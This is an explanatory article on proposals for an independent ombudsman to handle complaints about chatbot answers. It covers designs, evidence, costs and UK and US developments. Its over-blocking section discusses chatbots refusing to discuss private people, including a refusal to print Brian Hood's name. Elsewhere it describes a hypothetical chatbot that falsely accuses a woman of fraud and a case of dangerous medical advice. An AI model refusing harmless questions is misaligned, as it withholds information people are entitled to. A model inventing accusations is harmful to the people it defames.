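An outside body could do better than the companies' own channels, but only if it could see the conversation and make the company comply with its decision. Most proposals would not give it both powers. As of early December 2026, no country appears to have set up an ombudsman for complaints about chatbots' answers.

### Who has proposed what

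An ombudsman investigates individual complaints independently and recommends or orders a remedy. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, made an early case for an AI ombudsman, aimed at sectors where people had no formal way to settle a dispute. The ombudsman would be a single point of contact that would help people resolve complaints, direct them to a regulator when it couldn't, and inform the government about the harms people were reporting. The Institute proposed starting with a pilot.

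The Institute wanted the ombudsman to "represent the individual", unlike a regulator, which has to balance different interests. But *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes an ombudsman as an impartial intermediary. A company could fairly object if the people who helped write a complaint also ruled on it, so a pilot would need separate staff for the two roles.

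Both works point to financial ombudsmen as a model. Britain's ombudsman charges financial firms to cover its running costs, and its decisions bind the firm if the customer accepts them. Chatbot companies would fund a similar scheme, but it would run independently of them. A company could also create its own board, as Meta did with the Oversight Board, which has been urging AI developers to accept independent oversight.

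Other proposals are mainly about collecting complaints. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), counted at least 176 federal and state agencies that take consumer complaints. In *Complaints.gov*, Meyer (2025) proposes a single website to connect them. At first it would only direct people to the right agency. Later, agencies could link their systems to it, and people could file and track complaints on the site.

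*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed standard forms for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a system for passing reports to every company whose models might have the same flaw. These measures could protect many people, but they are designed for those who find flaws, who may not be the people harmed.

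| Design | Proposer or model | Does it decide individual cases? | What the complainant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI ombudsman | Ada Lovelace Institute | It helps to settle them; its power to rule is unclear | Help, and possibly a settlement |
| Industry-funded scheme | Financial ombudsmen | Yes | A ruling that can bind the company |
| Company-funded board | Meta's Oversight Board | Only those it selects | A ruling, if selected |
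| Complaints portal | Meyer | No | A referral, and later a reply from the company |
| Shared flaw reports | Longpre and colleagues | No | Possibly a safer model |

Meyer's portal would build on the CFPB's complaint system. The bureau sends each complaint to the company, which has about two weeks to confirm that the person is a customer, look into the problem and respond. In 2024 the bureau processed about 2.7 million complaints, and companies returned at least $93.5 million to people who had complained. That averages only about $34 per complaint, so most people probably received an explanation or a correction instead of money. Meyer gives the example of people whom a credit agency had wrongly recorded as dead.

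The CFPB also publishes complaints, with personal details removed, and includes the complainants' own accounts if they agree. The complaint form had no category for AI, but readers could search these accounts for the word "human" and find bank customers who couldn't get past automated systems to reach a person. A public database of chatbot complaints could reveal patterns in the same way. It would have to leave out the names of people whom a chatbot had defamed, to avoid spreading the accusations further.

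### Where complainants get stuck

Pi and Proctor divide the search for redress into four steps, each with its own obstacles.

Before people can complain, they have to know that AI has harmed them. In February 2017, the city of Pittsburgh began using an algorithm to predict crime, but the public didn't learn of it until October 2018. Some harms are visible only across many cases. The recruitment software of iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, but each applicant saw only their own rejection. An ombudsman who waits for complaints would miss cases like these, so the office would also need the power to start its own investigations.

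People then have to find somewhere to complain. Companies have little incentive to make this easy, and some deny the problem. When a user of an American eating disorder charity's chatbot described a troubling conversation, a vice-president of the charity publicly accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it. A portal would help people find an authority to contact, but many would first have to learn that the portal existed. Meyer describes a Maryland couple who didn't know that a state official could make their insurer pay for fertility drugs it had refused to cover.

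The third step is gathering evidence, which is hard when companies keep their systems secret. Teachers in Houston had to sue over software that rated their performance, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. It can also be unclear who is to blame when one company trains a model, another builds a product with it and a third puts it to use. A proposed EU directive on AI liability would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025.

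Finally, a person who gets a disappointing decision needs a way to challenge it, but many are worn out by then. Pi and Proctor quote the scholar Sara Ahmed: "You end up having to complain about how your complaint is handled."

A portal deals mainly with the second of these steps. For chatbots, the third is probably the most serious, and dealing with it requires a body that can demand records.

### Complaining about someone else's chat

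Suppose Nora Lind, who has never used a chatbot, applies to rent a flat. The landlord asks a chatbot about her, and it falsely says she has been convicted of fraud. The landlord turns her down, tells her why and shows her a screenshot.

Lind would have trouble with any scheme that closely copied the CFPB's rules, because the company could reply that she isn't a customer. A chatbot scheme would have to accept complaints from anyone an output names, depicts or harms. There is a precedent in the EU's rules for social media, which let people who report a post contest the platform's decision.

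Lind also needs evidence from a conversation that belongs to the landlord. An ombudsman could order the company to preserve the chat and show the relevant passage to the ombudsman's staff in confidence. Lind would learn what the chatbot wrote about her, but nothing about the landlord's other questions. This would intrude on the landlord's privacy, since the landlord might have discussed an illness in the same chat, but it would intrude less than a lawsuit in which a court releases the logs to the other side.

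The chatbot may have made the same accusation to other people. The company could search its stored chats for Lind's name and send a correction to the accounts concerned, without telling her or the ombudsman who holds them. This would mean searching millions of private conversations to protect one person, which sounds alarming, although companies already scan chats automatically for dangerous content. A sensible rule might allow such a search only after the ombudsman has found that the accusation was false and serious.

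### Proof when the answer doesn't come back

A company will often report that it can't reproduce the answer or has withdrawn the model. An ombudsman should separate the question of whether the chatbot accused Lind of fraud in the landlord's chat from the question of whether it is likely to do so again.

The log can settle the first question even if the model no longer exists. If the company should have kept the log but didn't, the ombudsman could accept the screenshot unless there were signs that someone had faked it. Without such a rule, a company could defeat a complaint by deleting its records.

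The second question calls for repeated tests of the current model. If the model produces the accusation once in 100 tries on average, and the tries are independent, 300 tries have about a 95% chance of producing it at least once. At a rate of one in 10,000, the same chance would take about 30,000 tries. Software can run tests on that scale and flag suspicious answers for a person to read. The testers should use the landlord's wording and several variations, because a model that never produces the accusation for "Nora Lind" might still produce it for "Nora Lind, the accountant from Leeds". They should also switch web search on if the landlord had it on.

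If the log is missing and the model has been withdrawn, testers would need the old version. A law could require companies to keep each major version in working order for a year after withdrawal. Storing the weights would be cheap compared with running them, but the search results and system prompt from the day of the conversation would also matter, and these are easy to lose.

### One false accusation, three procedures

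Lind wants the landlord to know the truth and the chatbot to stop accusing her. She may also want compensation for the flat. The table compares three bodies that might hear her case. The ombudsman is hypothetical and has the powers described above.

| | Ombudsman with legal powers | Company-funded board | Complaints portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it take her case? | Yes | Only if the board selected it | Yes, if it accepted non-customers |
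| Could it see the chat? | Yes, by order | If the company had agreed to this | No, though an agency might |
| What could it order? | A correction sent to the landlord, limited compensation, and repeated tests | Whatever the company had agreed to in advance | Nothing |
| Who would enforce it? | A court | The company itself | An agency, if it chose to act |
| What would happen to the model? | The company would have to show that the accusation had become rare | The board could recommend a change | Her complaint might reveal a pattern |

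The portal would probably be quickest. If the company were willing to help, she could have a correction within about two weeks, which might be soon enough to save the flat. If the company refused, she would need an authority with more power. A board would be a poor choice for someone in a hurry, but if it chose her case, it could use the case to examine how the chatbot treats private people in general.

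An ombudsman is Lind's best chance of compensation from a company that resists. The office would do better to order a result than a technical fix. For instance, it could require that fewer than one in 1,000 tests lead the chatbot to accuse her of a crime, and that it still answer harmless questions about her correctly. Blocking her name would meet only the first requirement.

An outside body would need the power to make binding rulings as much as it would need access to evidence. Appeals Centre Europe often has to rule without seeing the disputed material, and platforms can ignore its rulings. Under a chatbot scheme with the same weaknesses, Lind could win a ruling and still not get a correction.

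### A billion users

The cost of a scheme for a chatbot with a billion users would depend on how many people complain. If one user in 10,000 brought a case each year and each case took four hours, the scheme would handle 100,000 cases a year and need about 250 caseworkers, each working 1,600 hours. At $100,000 per caseworker, including overheads, it would cost $25 million a year, or 2.5 cents per user. If one user in 1,000 complained, it would cost $250 million. Complaints from non-users like Lind would add to either figure.

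Account bans could easily overwhelm such a scheme. In the first half of 2026, about 356,000 appeals to Anthropic didn't lead to a reversal. If a tenth of those had gone to an ombudsman, one company would have produced about 36,000 cases in six months. A new scheme might therefore start with false accusations and serious injuries, and leave bans until later.

The CFPB copes with millions of complaints by making companies answer first. An ombudsman could do the same and take only the cases companies don't resolve. It could also group similar cases. Pi and Proctor favour collective procedures for harms that affect many people, and a ruling on one kind of false accusation could apply to hundreds of complainants. According to FHIO's advice for ombudsman schemes, *AI small voices and access to justice*, an ombudsman could use AI to find similar complaints while people made the decisions.

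Companies could fund the scheme through an annual levy and a fee for each case. The fee would encourage them to settle good complaints early, but it would also encourage them to pay off weak ones, which some people would exploit. Public funding avoids this problem but leaves the scheme dependent on the government's budget. If companies fund it, a law should set the amount, so that a company can't cut its contribution after losing a case.

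### Duplication and over-blocking

Courts and data protection authorities can already deal with some complaints about chatbots, so a new body could leave people even more confused about where to go. In Britain, at least 13 regulators have responsibilities related to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The regulators complained to Parliament about money and coordination as much as about their powers.

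Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted a similar argument when it rejected the idea of a human rights ombudsperson. Local Government Lawyer's *MPs and peers call for “greater human rights focus” in Ombudsperson system* reports that one reason was the risk of "overlap with the functions of existing bodies". The Ombudsman Association's *OA response to Joint Committee on Human Rights* also opposed a new office that would cut across existing schemes.

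But those existing schemes already considered human rights in complaints about public services. No comparable scheme exists for someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, and suing is slow and costly, so the case for a new body is strongest for people like the man who took sodium bromide. The case is weaker for Lind, because a false statement about a conviction is personal data, and a data protection authority could order a correction. Giving that authority more staff and better testing equipment might help her sooner than a new office would.

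Pi and Proctor consider both adding AI expertise to existing ombudsmen and creating specialised ones. One of their examples supports the first option. After Finnish police used the facial recognition software Clearview AI to identify possible victims of child abuse, the country's data protection ombudsman ordered that the victims be told and their data erased. The ombudsman is Finland's data protection authority and didn't need a new AI law to act.

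A harder objection is that an ombudsman could lead companies to block too much. If every false accusation could cost a company a case fee and compensation, its safest policy would be to make its chatbot refuse to discuss private people at all, and perhaps public figures with criminal convictions too. Someone checking whether a builder had a record of fraud would then get no answer, even if the builder had one.

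An ombudsman could reduce the pressure on companies to block too much by awarding compensation only when a company had failed to take reasonable care, and by also hearing complaints about wrongful blocking. Brian Hood, the Australian whistleblower whose name ChatGPT refused to print, would have had good grounds for such a complaint. But a person whom a chatbot calls a criminal has a stronger reason to complain than any of the thousands of people who each miss one useful answer. The ombudsman would therefore have to test for excessive refusals without waiting for complaints.

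### What exists in late 2026

Britain has come closest to a serious political debate about such a body. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 the campaign organisation Open Rights Group called for an independent AI watchdog that would be accountable to Parliament and could block the use of AI systems and require audits. Eleven days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that gaps between regulators would leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

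The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single statutory body that would be the "central point of contact for raising concerns" and could punish wrongdoing. That would give Lind somewhere to write, but a body can receive concerns and supervise companies without ruling on each person's case, as Ofcom does.

The new body would need legislation. In July 2024 the government promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but no dedicated bill had appeared by October 2026, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The government had until 14 November to reply to the committee. It missed that deadline, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and academics urged the prime minister to act.

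A bill before New York's city council would create an office of AI oversight inside the city's consumer protection department. The office's director would have to "receive, review, and respond to" complaints and run an online portal for them, according to the NYC Council (2026). The duty to respond would be an improvement on the Federal Trade Commission, which doesn't answer the reports it receives. However, the office would cover only AI uses that break consumer protection laws, and it could recommend enforcement but not order a remedy. The bill was introduced in May and was still in committee in June.

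A New Hampshire bill proposed an AI oversight post in the state's justice department and a right to sue over deceptive uses of AI. The state senate removed both, according to Citizens Count's *SB 657 (2026)* (2026).

Ireland is giving new powers under the EU's AI Act to bodies that already protect fundamental rights, including the Ombudsman for Children's Office. That office investigates complaints about public bodies, schools and voluntary hospitals, so a parent couldn't ordinarily use it to complain about a chatbot company. In *OCO Observations GS Regulation of AI* (2026), the office asked for the law to guarantee extra resources for the new work.
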